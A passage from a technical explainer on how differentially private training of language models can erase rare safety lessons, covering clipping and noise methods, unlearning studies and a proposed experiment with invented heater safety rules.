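The developer can also train on public safety examples before the private stage, or alternate between public and private steps. If the public safety examples come last, no later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals the model learns from them.

The rule no longer applies if private data re-enters the process. If the hospital's staff read patients' conversations to find the chatbot's mistakes and then write dialogues about those mistakes, the dialogues may carry private information into the final model. Demelius and colleagues stress that choosing training settings by their results on patient records also leaks additional private information.

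A training stage without noise can teach rare facts well if its data contains them, as it did in the experiment with invented one-sentence facts. But the model may miss some facts in private pretraining that nobody thinks to include in safety training. Dialogues that state exact doses might even encourage a chatbot to invent doses for emergencies it knows nothing about.

The last stage of Ngong and colleagues' method has the same limitation. The private model writes the training text, and the filters check it for grammar, logical consistency and repetition. A fact the model never learned is unlikely to appear in that text. No published experiment appears to have measured how much rare knowledge safety training restores after private pretraining. A developer should therefore include reference texts, such as public poison-center guidelines, in the noise-free stage along with examples of good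 answers.

### Adding new examples instead of copying old ones

If a safety lesson has to stay in private training, the developer can include more sequences that teach it. At VaultGemma's settings, going from 48 sequences with perfectly aligned gradients to 96 would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from one to two.

Halving the noise multiplier from 0.614 to 0.307 would improve the ratio just as much. But it would improve it for every lesson in the data, including hazardous ones, and weaken the privacy of every sequence. In the experiment with one-sentence facts, halving the multiplier from 1.0 to 0.5 raised ε from 6 to 30. Adding 48 independent sequences instead leaves the ε for each sequence at 2 or slightly below.

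Copying private examples lacks this advantage. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that a record appearing ten times has ten times the original ε, just as under the group privacy rule.

A formula in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why duplicating a record weakens its privacy protection. The protection from Gaussian noise depends on the amount of noise divided by the largest change that one record can cause. If both copies of a record enter the same batch, they can change the sum of the gradients by twice the clipping bound, so in that step the record has only the protection that half the noise would give a single copy.

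Rewriting private examples causes the same problem. SMOTE, a common technique for rare classes, creates new examples by blending a rare example with one of its nearest neighbors, so one private record can influence many new examples. For data with 25 features, Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that training with a nominal ε of 1 would have an actual ε of about 213. If a language model paraphrases a private crisis conversation ten times, that conversation contributes eleven records. A new dialogue that a specialist writes from general knowledge is independent of the private records.

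New examples should also vary, because a model trained on fifty copies of one sentence may learn only that sentence. Dialogues with different children, symptoms and wording are more likely to teach the underlying advice. However, their gradients align less closely than those of identical examples, so the developer will probably need more than the ideal 48.

Adding more examples of a rare class can help more with private training than without it. Rosenblatt and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that separates two classes at the midpoint between their averages. Their upper bound on its error includes one part due to ordinary sampling and another due to privacy noise. If the common class stays the same size while the rare class grows from one example per hundred common ones to one per ten, the sampling part falls by a factor of about 3 and the privacy part by a factor of about 10.

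### Giving rare examples more weight

A developer might instead give each rare example ten times the weight. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the algorithm applies the weight before clipping, because clipping still limits the example's gradient to the same length.

For the same reason, the weight may have no effect. The rare example in the first section had a gradient of (3, 4), which clipping shortened to (0.6, 0.8). A weight of ten would make the gradient (30, 40), and clipping would again shorten it to (0.6, 0.8). Larger weights help only when a gradient is shorter than the clipping bound, and the gradients of rare examples are often long.

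A tenfold weight applied after clipping would take effect, but it would let the example change the sum ten times as much, so the developer would need ten times as much noise to keep the same guarantee. Weights that depend on how many private examples each group has can also reveal something about the data, so Xu and colleagues add noise to those counts.

Another option is to train a generator privately and have it produce as many rare examples as common ones. Generating examples is post-processing, so the generator can produce any number of them without further privacy loss. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested this on tabular data with about 9 to 130 common examples for each rare one, and it worked best on average among the methods they tried. But balancing the proportions doesn't restore facts the generator failed to learn, and the private text generators in the experiment with invented creatures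 lost most of the facts.

### Pairs of examples that differ in one detail

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, added examples to counteract stereotypes. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and compared the toxicity of its continuations of prompts about men and women. Continuations of the prompts about women were more toxic on average, by 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.052 after private fine-tuning at an ε of 3, and 0.087 at an ε of 20. They think private training widens the gap by reducing the influence of sentences that contradict stereotypes, but this doesn't explain why the gap was larger at an ε of 20, where privacy is weaker. They found no smooth trend across values of ε.

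Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of a training sentence with the gendered words swapped. For example, "he" in a sentence about a doctor becomes "she" in the copy. The researchers used a list of 248 words and varied the proportion of sentences copied from none to all. Private training generally increased bias less when more sentences were copied. The correlation was −0.97 for how often the model mentioned men or women, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for negative sentiment. Each correlation comes from only five proportions, so the exact values are uncertain.

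Srivastava and colleagues do not discuss how the twins affect the privacy guarantee. If every private sentence has a twin and each counts as a separate record, the original sentence influences two records and its ε doubles. A developer could avoid this by averaging the gradients of a sentence and its twin before clipping, so that the pair counts as one record.

Pairs that swap gender teach a model that a detail should not change the rest of the text, but pairs for a rare safety behavior would need to teach it that a detail does change the answer. One dialogue could involve a two-year-old who has swallowed a battery, and its twin a ten-month-old who has also swallowed one but must not have honey. Such pairs might keep the model from giving the common response to both, though this is an inference from the results on gender. A word list could change the child's age, but someone who knows the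 medical advice would have to write the new answer.

### Using larger batches

The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the share of the data in each batch, so doubling the batch size doubles the ratio for every lesson if the number of steps and the noise multiplier stay the same. Likewise, in Xu and colleagues' analysis, the error that noise adds to a group's average gradient is inversely proportional to the number of the group's examples in the batch.

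Larger batches also raise ε unless the developer adds noise to compensate, but VaultGemma's low noise multiplier makes ε needlessly high for its signal-to-noise ratio. By the short formula from Sander and colleagues, a multiplier of 2.5 at the same ε of 2 would allow a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.29 for one sequence, up from 0.021. An isolated lesson would then need three or four perfectly aligned sequences instead of 48.

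Over 100,000 steps, this would take batches of about 29 million sequences and 56 times VaultGemma's computation. It would also make a hazardous detail that appears in three or four sequences just as easy to learn.

### Setting a clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues' method, DPSGD-F, gives each group its own clipping bound. At every step, it performs four operations:

1. It counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base bound, and adds noise to the counts.
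2. It sets a higher bound for groups in which a larger share of gradients exceed the base bound.
3. It clips each example's gradient to its group's bound.
4. It adds noise in proportion to the highest bound of any group.

The formula for the second operation is

group's bound = base bound × (1 + share of the group above the base bound / share of the batch above it)

Suppose the base bound is 1, and 30% of all gradients in the batch exceed it, compared with 90% of the gradients in a rare group. The rare group's bound is then 1 + 0.9/0.3, or 4. A common group in which 30% of the gradients exceed the base bound gets a bound of 2. Because the noise is scaled to the bound of 4, the common group has stronger privacy than the rare one.

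Esipova and colleagues later tested DPSGD-F against their own method. Both groups of researchers used handwritten digits with few examples of "8". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of private training lost compared with ordinary training.

| Training | "8", Xu and colleagues | "2", Xu and colleagues | "8", Esipova and colleagues | "2", Esipova and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
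| DP-SGD, bound of 1 | 68.1 | 7.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 |
| DP-SGD, bound of 5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DPSGD-F | 4.3 | 2.8 | 24.9 | 8.5 |
| Global scaling, adaptive | not tested | not tested | 18.8 | 6.0 |

DPSGD-F helped in both tests, but far less in the second. In the first, raising the clipping bound to 5 was enough to remove most of the loss. A higher bound also makes each training step larger, so some of that improvement may have come from a better effective learning rate.

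The noisy counts added little privacy loss, only about 0.01 of the total ε of 6.55, and Xu and colleagues compensated by running 19 fewer steps out of nearly 13,000. To keep the loss this low, they added noise with a standard deviation of 8 to the counts. A typical batch contained only two or three images of the digit 8, so its count at any one step was mostly noise. The counts would be even less informative for a safety lesson with a support count of three.

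DPSGD-F also needs a group label for every training example. Digits and census records have obvious groups, but for a language model, someone would first have to decide which of billions of training sequences belong to a group such as "exceptions to emergency advice".

### Scaling all gradients by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues developed a method that needs no group labels. It chooses a length, Z, that few gradients are expected to exceed, and multiplies every gradient by the clipping bound divided by Z. It clips any gradient longer than Z to the bound. It then adds noise as usual and uses a noisy count of the longest gradients to adjust Z for the next step.

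For the three gradients in the first section, Z could be 5. With a clipping bound of 1, the method divides them all by 5.

| Example | Original gradient | Ordinary clipping | Global scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a common lesson | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.12, 0) |
| B, the same common lesson | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.16, 0) |
| C, a rare lesson | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (4.4, 4) | (2.0, 0.8) | (0.88, 0.8) |

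The scaled sum has the same direction as the original, so the common lesson no longer dominates the update. But the rare lesson's push is still (0.6, 0.8) and the noise is as strong as before, so the noise still reverses the push on the second parameter about one time in five. Because the common lesson is now weaker, the noise also reverses the push on the first parameter about one time in five, up from one in forty.

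Global scaling therefore reduces competition from common examples without making the signal from rare examples stronger relative to the noise. DPSGD-F has the same limitation because it raises the noise along with the highest bound. These methods could help with an exception such as the ban on honey for infants, where many common examples push toward a different answer, but they will probably help much less with an isolated fact such as the dose.

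In Esipova and colleagues' experiments, global scaling improved accuracy for both common and rare groups. One task was to classify faces as male or female in a dataset where relatively few people wore glasses. At an ε of 2.49, accuracy on faces with glasses was 74.0% with DP-SGD, 79.7% with DPSGD-F and 84.5% with adaptive global scaling, compared with 89.7% without privacy. The noisy count added almost nothing to ε. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, it has the same effect on ε as lowering the noise multiplier by 0.5%.

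The results depend on how the method adjusts Z. Global scaling is equivalent to ordinary clipping with a bound of Z and a lower learning rate. Zhao and colleagues found that automatic adjustment can make this bound far too small. In their example, the method estimates the average of a dataset in which 60% of values are near 0 and 40% are near 1. As the estimate approaches 0, most gradients become short, so the method lowers the bound. It then clips the minority's long gradients until each counts no more than a majority example, and the estimate settles at 0 instead of 0.4.

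The same could happen to rare exceptions. Late in training, a model has learned the common response, and only the exceptions still produce long gradients. Zhao and colleagues address the problem by setting a minimum for the bound. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points compared with adjustment without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a fixed bound. Demelius and colleagues also conclude that adaptive global scaling may not be robust to different training settings.

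*SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cutoff in clipping with a smooth curve that preserves more of the differences in length between gradients. It reduced gaps between groups, but only when combined with an adaptive bound. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) instead aims to give groups a similar risk of exposing their data, by lowering the clipping bound for groups that contribute more to the overall gradient. If rare examples have the longest gradients, this could suppress what the model learns from them, which DPSGD-F tries to preserve. A developer would then have to decide whether equal accuracy or equal privacy matters more.

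### Choosing which rare examples to keep

None of these changes to the algorithm can separate safety examples from other rare examples. Xu and colleagues note that the direction of the noise does not favor any group. Larger batches and global scaling don't need labels, but that also means they help a model learn a rare hazardous detail as readily as a rare safety fact.

The more selective methods train on the safety examples without noise, write more of them or give them a higher clipping bound, so someone must first identify those examples. A person or classifier that can do this can usually identify many of the hazardous documents too, and the developer could remove those from the training data, as with the filters described earlier. Noise would then not be needed to suppress the removed documents, and it would only make the remaining rare facts harder to learn.

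Some documents contain both safety advice and hazardous information. For example, a parent can use a warning that two cleaning products release a poisonous gas when mixed to avoid the danger, but an attacker can use the same warning to make the gas. If the developer protects the document during training, the model learns the hazard, but if the developer removes it, the model may lose the warning. Noise can't erase the hazard and keep the warning either, because both depend on the same fact.

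Noise could still help erase hazards that nobody has recognized. A developer could train on known safety examples without noise and use private training for everything else. Suppose the data contains 10,000 facts that each appear in three documents, including 500 known safety facts and 10 unrecognized hazards. This plan could preserve the 500 safety facts and erase most of the 10 hazards, but it would also erase most of the other 9,490 facts. Some of those would probably be safety facts that the developer missed, because a developer who can't list every rare hazard is unlikely to have listed every rare safety fact.

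## Testing a trained model for lost safety behaviors

An overall safety score can hide the loss of rare safety behaviors. If rare situations make up 1% of a test and private training makes the model newly fail half of them, the score falls by only 0.5 percentage points, or five extra failures in a test of 1,000 cases. If the model's true accuracy is about 95%, its score on a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a developer could easily mistake the loss for chance. The developer has to score rare situations separately to find the loss.

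### What average tests missed in unlearning

Researchers who test unlearning have had a similar problem. They usually test whether a method can remove a random sample of the training data, which seldom contains unusual records. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied this with emails from the energy company Enron, in which Houston's telephone area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's appears once.

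They fine-tuned language models on these emails and then tried to remove one of three sets:

- a random set of emails
- the same emails with only the area code changed, to the rarest one
- real emails with the rarest area codes

Because the first two sets differ only in the area code, a consistent difference between their results must come from the area code's rarity. To measure what remained after unlearning, the researchers used an attack that uses the model's error on an email to guess whether the email was in the training data. Their leakage score compares the attack's success with its success against a model retrained without the emails to be unlearned. A perfect unlearning method would score 0. The table shows results for GPT-2.

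| Method | Random emails | Rare code swapped in | Real emails with rare codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

In most cases across the study's methods, attacks, datasets and models, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare sets than in the random test. For SCRUB, it was 50% higher with the swapped code and 92% higher for the real rare emails.

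The first row shows that the rare emails, those with the swapped code, leaked more than the random emails even before unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced leakage by 53% for the random emails and 51% for the rare ones, and SCRUB reduced it by 12% and 11%. Each method worked about equally well on both groups in this comparison, but because the rare emails started from a higher level, the average test still understated their risk after unlearning.

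The rare sets did not always have the worst results. With a Llama 2 model, gradient ascent overcorrected, and did so more for the random emails. Wei, Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting whichever of the three results is furthest from zero. This rule is sensible for safety tests too, but the worst of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the problem unless researchers repeat the training.

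Langevin unlearning, which uses DP-SGD both to train the original model and to remove data, had the best overall balance between leakage and text quality. But the study measured quality with perplexity and similarity scores, which can stay good when a model loses rare facts.

Krishnan and colleagues later found that frequently mentioned facts are harder to unlearn. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but the two studies measured different things. A rare area code can make an email easier to recognize as training data, even if the model can't produce the number. A model can also still produce a fact stated in many documents after losing the traces of any one of them. Testing what the model can still produce is more relevant to safety, because a parent needs it to give the right advice.

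### A proposed experiment with invented rules

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed here. Researchers would add invented lessons to the training data and vary how many documents teach each one.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study memorization without privacy noise. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items assigned 0 copies showed how well a model could do on items it had not seen.

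For the proposed experiment, the planted lessons could be safety rules for invented household heaters. They would cover the three kinds of safety behavior discussed earlier:

- **A shared pattern:** switch off a Velmo heater if it smells of smoke, as with most appliances.
- **An exception:** leave a Tarvo heater on if it smells of smoke, because its fan has to clear the fumes.
- **A rare fact:** wait 35 minutes before opening a Brenn heater.

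The researchers would also plant "restricted" facts about other invented heaters, such as how many seconds a user must hold a button to open the service menu. These facts would be harmless, but the researchers would treat them as knowledge to keep out of the model.

The restricted facts should match the rare safety facts in length, wording and type of answer. DP-SGD does not use the label "restricted", so the two groups should survive equally often, and a large difference would suggest the researchers matched them badly. Comparing restricted facts with the other two kinds of rule is more useful. If shared patterns survive with ten documents and restricted facts do not, noise could be useful for hazards and safety rules supported by about ten documents.

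Each lesson would have a support count of 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, with the 0 group as the comparison. The researchers should assign the counts at random and redraw them for each training run, so that an easy lesson doesn't always end up in the same group. Each document should have its own wording and fit within one privacy unit. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that, at high counts, their larger model recalled facts from a person's name alone more accurately after training on varied biographies than after training on exact copies.

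With 150 safety rules and 150 restricted facts at each copy count, the experiment would need 333,300 planted documents. Using only 30 of each at the highest count would reduce this to 93,300, or less than 1% of a ten-million-document training set. The results would apply only to training sets of similar size, because in *Hubble* the same number of copies had a weaker effect on a model trained on 500 billion tokens than on one trained on 100 billion.

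Short pilot runs should come first, to find settings at which the ordinary model learns most singletons and the private model learns most lessons that appear in 1,000 documents. With too little training, even the ordinary model would miss most singletons, as happened with the invented creatures, and noise would have nothing to erase. The private model would miss every lesson if the noise were too strong. Several passes through the data may be necessary, as in the 15-pass experiment by Ramesh and colleagues.

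### Four versions of the training

The researchers would train four versions of the model: an ordinary one, one with per-example clipping, one with noise, and one with both. All four would start from the same parameters and use the same batches. This extends the comparison that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made for the rare digit "8".

Demelius and colleagues found that settings chosen for ordinary training can exaggerate the harm from private training. The researchers should therefore compare the four versions twice, once with the same settings for all of them and once with each version tuned separately. The first comparison would help to isolate the effects of clipping and noise, and the second would show what a competent developer could expect.

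The tuned private version will probably need much larger batches. Liu and colleagues' private training used batches 16 times as large as their ordinary training did, and about 5.3 times as much computation.

### A control with the same overall loss

Private training usually makes a language model weaker in general, and weaker models tend to get fewer rare facts right even when trained without noise. Comparing the private model only with the full ordinary model therefore can't show whether it lost rare lessons selectively or is just weaker overall. The experiment also needs an ordinary model whose overall loss matches the private model's on text that contains none of the planted lessons.

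Whether VaultGemma appears to have lost trivia knowledge depends on which model it is compared with. It answered far fewer trivia questions correctly than Gemma 3 1B, but more than the older GPT-2 1.5B. The paper *VaultGemma* describes GPT-2 as performing similarly across the benchmarks, so by that comparison the newer model's trivia score is higher than its general ability would suggest. But GPT-2 is a poor control because it was trained on different and much older data.

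Good evidence supports matching models by loss. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At the same perplexity, models of different sizes had made the most progress on similar tokens, and perplexity predicted their behavior better than size or computation did. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models with equal loss did about equally well on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

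Matching models by loss is imperfect. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models could do better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and that the training algorithm also mattered. The experiment should therefore include two equal-loss controls, one whose training is stopped early and one that is smaller.

These controls have different weaknesses. If the first stops after 40% of the steps, each planted document appears in only 40% as many batches, so the model may fail to learn rare lessons for that reason alone. The smaller model is trained on every document as often as the private one, but has less capacity to memorize. If the private model does clearly worse than both controls on rare lessons and about as well on common ones, the loss is probably selective. If its score on rare lessons falls between the two controls' scores, the result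 is unclear.

Some invented results show how to use the control.

| Model | Rules with 10 documents | Rules with 1,000 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, full training | 90% | 99% |
| Ordinary, equal loss | 70% | 95% |
| Private | 40% | 95% |

With ten documents, the private model scores 50 points lower than the fully trained one. General weakness would explain 20 of those points, and selective loss would explain the other 30. With 1,000 documents, general weakness would explain the whole difference.

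Two earlier experiments came close to this comparison by using private and ordinary models with similar accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's next-word experiment, the private models trained for two or three times as many rounds to reach similar accuracy, but still did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies. Berrada and colleagues' private X-ray models also came close to ordinary accuracy, but their gaps between patient groups weren't consistently wider. Private training can therefore cause selective loss even when overall accuracy is similar, but it doesn't always do so.

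The researchers should report the scores as well as the gaps, because very weak models can have small gaps too. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of private training on medical images, models that started from random parameters had AUC scores between 46% and 54% in every patient group, which is close to guessing.

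### New wordings and near misses

A model may recognize the wording of a training document without having learned the rule. The test should therefore cover each rule in new words and include near misses, where a small change makes a different answer correct. For the Tarvo heater, a near miss could describe the same smell coming from a Velmo heater, which the user should switch off.

*Hubble* shows why near misses are necessary. Some of its planted questions came from WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of similar sentences with different answers. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on questions they had never seen. Changing the format could also hurt performance. When the models had trained on questions in multiple-choice form, their accuracy on a fill-in version fell as the number of copies in the training data rose.

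A safety rule should count as learned only if the model applies it without hints, because a user in an emergency may ask only once. But a restricted fact should count as learned if any reasonable method brings it out, such as asking the model directly, having it choose between answers, or having it complete a document. When Krishnan and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to certain questions, the models could still complete biographies containing the same facts with at least 98% accuracy.

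The researchers should also record the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which can reveal weaker learning. For some passages in *Hubble*, this kind of measure detected memorization after 4 copies, while a test of exact recitation detected it only after 16.

### How many cases and training runs

Suppose a model handles a fraction p₁ of rare situations correctly before a change in training and p₂ afterwards. A standard approximation for the number of test cases per model is

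cases = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Fall in accuracy | Cases per model |
| --- | --- |
| 99% to 97% | about 770 |
| 99% to 95% | about 280 |
| 99% to 90% | about 100 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |

The approximation is somewhat optimistic when failures are few. For a fall from 99% to 95%, an exact test would need about 330 cases.

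The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but ten questions about one rule are not, since a model that has lost the rule will probably fail most of them. With m questions per rule and a correlation of r between their results, the effective number of cases is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. If r is 0.5, then 280 questions about 28 rules are equivalent to about 51 independent cases. The proposed 150 rules with ten questions each would be equivalent to about 270, almost enough to detect a fall from 99% to 95%. The 50 rules of one kind would be equivalent to about 90, nearly enough to detect a fall from 99% to 90%.

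Even if a model passes 300 independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. A developer may need the larger test when a mistake could kill a child.

Repeated training runs matter because the noise can change a model's answer to a particular case. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, trained 5,000 models on the same breast-imaging records, changing only the random noise. Of the models trained at an ε of 0.5, 42% classified one patient's malignant tumor as benign. The models disagreed fairly little on average on this dataset, so their overall results did little to reveal such cases.

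Training each of the four versions and two controls five times would take 30 runs, not counting any separate tuning. That should give a reasonable estimate of the average loss at each support count, but a much less precise one for any single rule. Even if a rule survived in ten out of ten runs, its true survival rate could be as low as 74%. A developer should therefore test the specific model that users will receive.

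The researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance. Testing three altered versions against the ordinary one, at four support counts and for two types of lesson, takes 24 comparisons. With a 5% false alarm rate, about one of them would look significant by chance. The best main comparison is probably between the private model and the equal-loss controls on safety rules with ten documents.

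### What to do with the results

| Result | Decision it supports |
| --- | --- |
| The ordinary model also misses the rare lessons | Add examples or train for longer, then repeat the test. |
| The private model keeps safety rules but loses restricted facts with the same support | Consider noise for hazards in that range, and compare it with filtering. |
| It loses both, and does worse than both equal-loss controls | Teach the safety rules without noise, and don't rely on noise to filter hazards. |
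| It loses both, but no more than the equal-loss controls do | Improve the private model in general before changing how it learns rare examples. |
| It keeps both | Use another method to remove hazards. |
| It loses safety rules but keeps restricted facts | Don't release the model. Check the matching of the lessons and retrain. |
| It passes the trained wording but fails near misses | Add varied examples and pairs that differ in one detail. |
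| Results for the same rule vary widely between runs | Test every model before release, including retrained ones. |

Comparing the four versions can help the developer choose a repair. If clipping alone causes most of the loss, a higher clipping bound or global scaling may help. If noise alone causes most of it, larger batches are a better first step. If the loss appears mainly when clipping and noise are combined, the developer may have to try both kinds of repair.

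A developer with a finished model can use the same tests with real safety lessons. For the swallowed battery, the cases should include a two-year-old who can have honey, a ten-month-old who can't, and a question about the dose. The developer should estimate the support count of each lesson from the training data and report results by count. A suitable control will be harder to find, because few developers train a second model on the same data without noise. Without a control, the tests can show that the model gives dangerous advice, but not whether noise is the reason.
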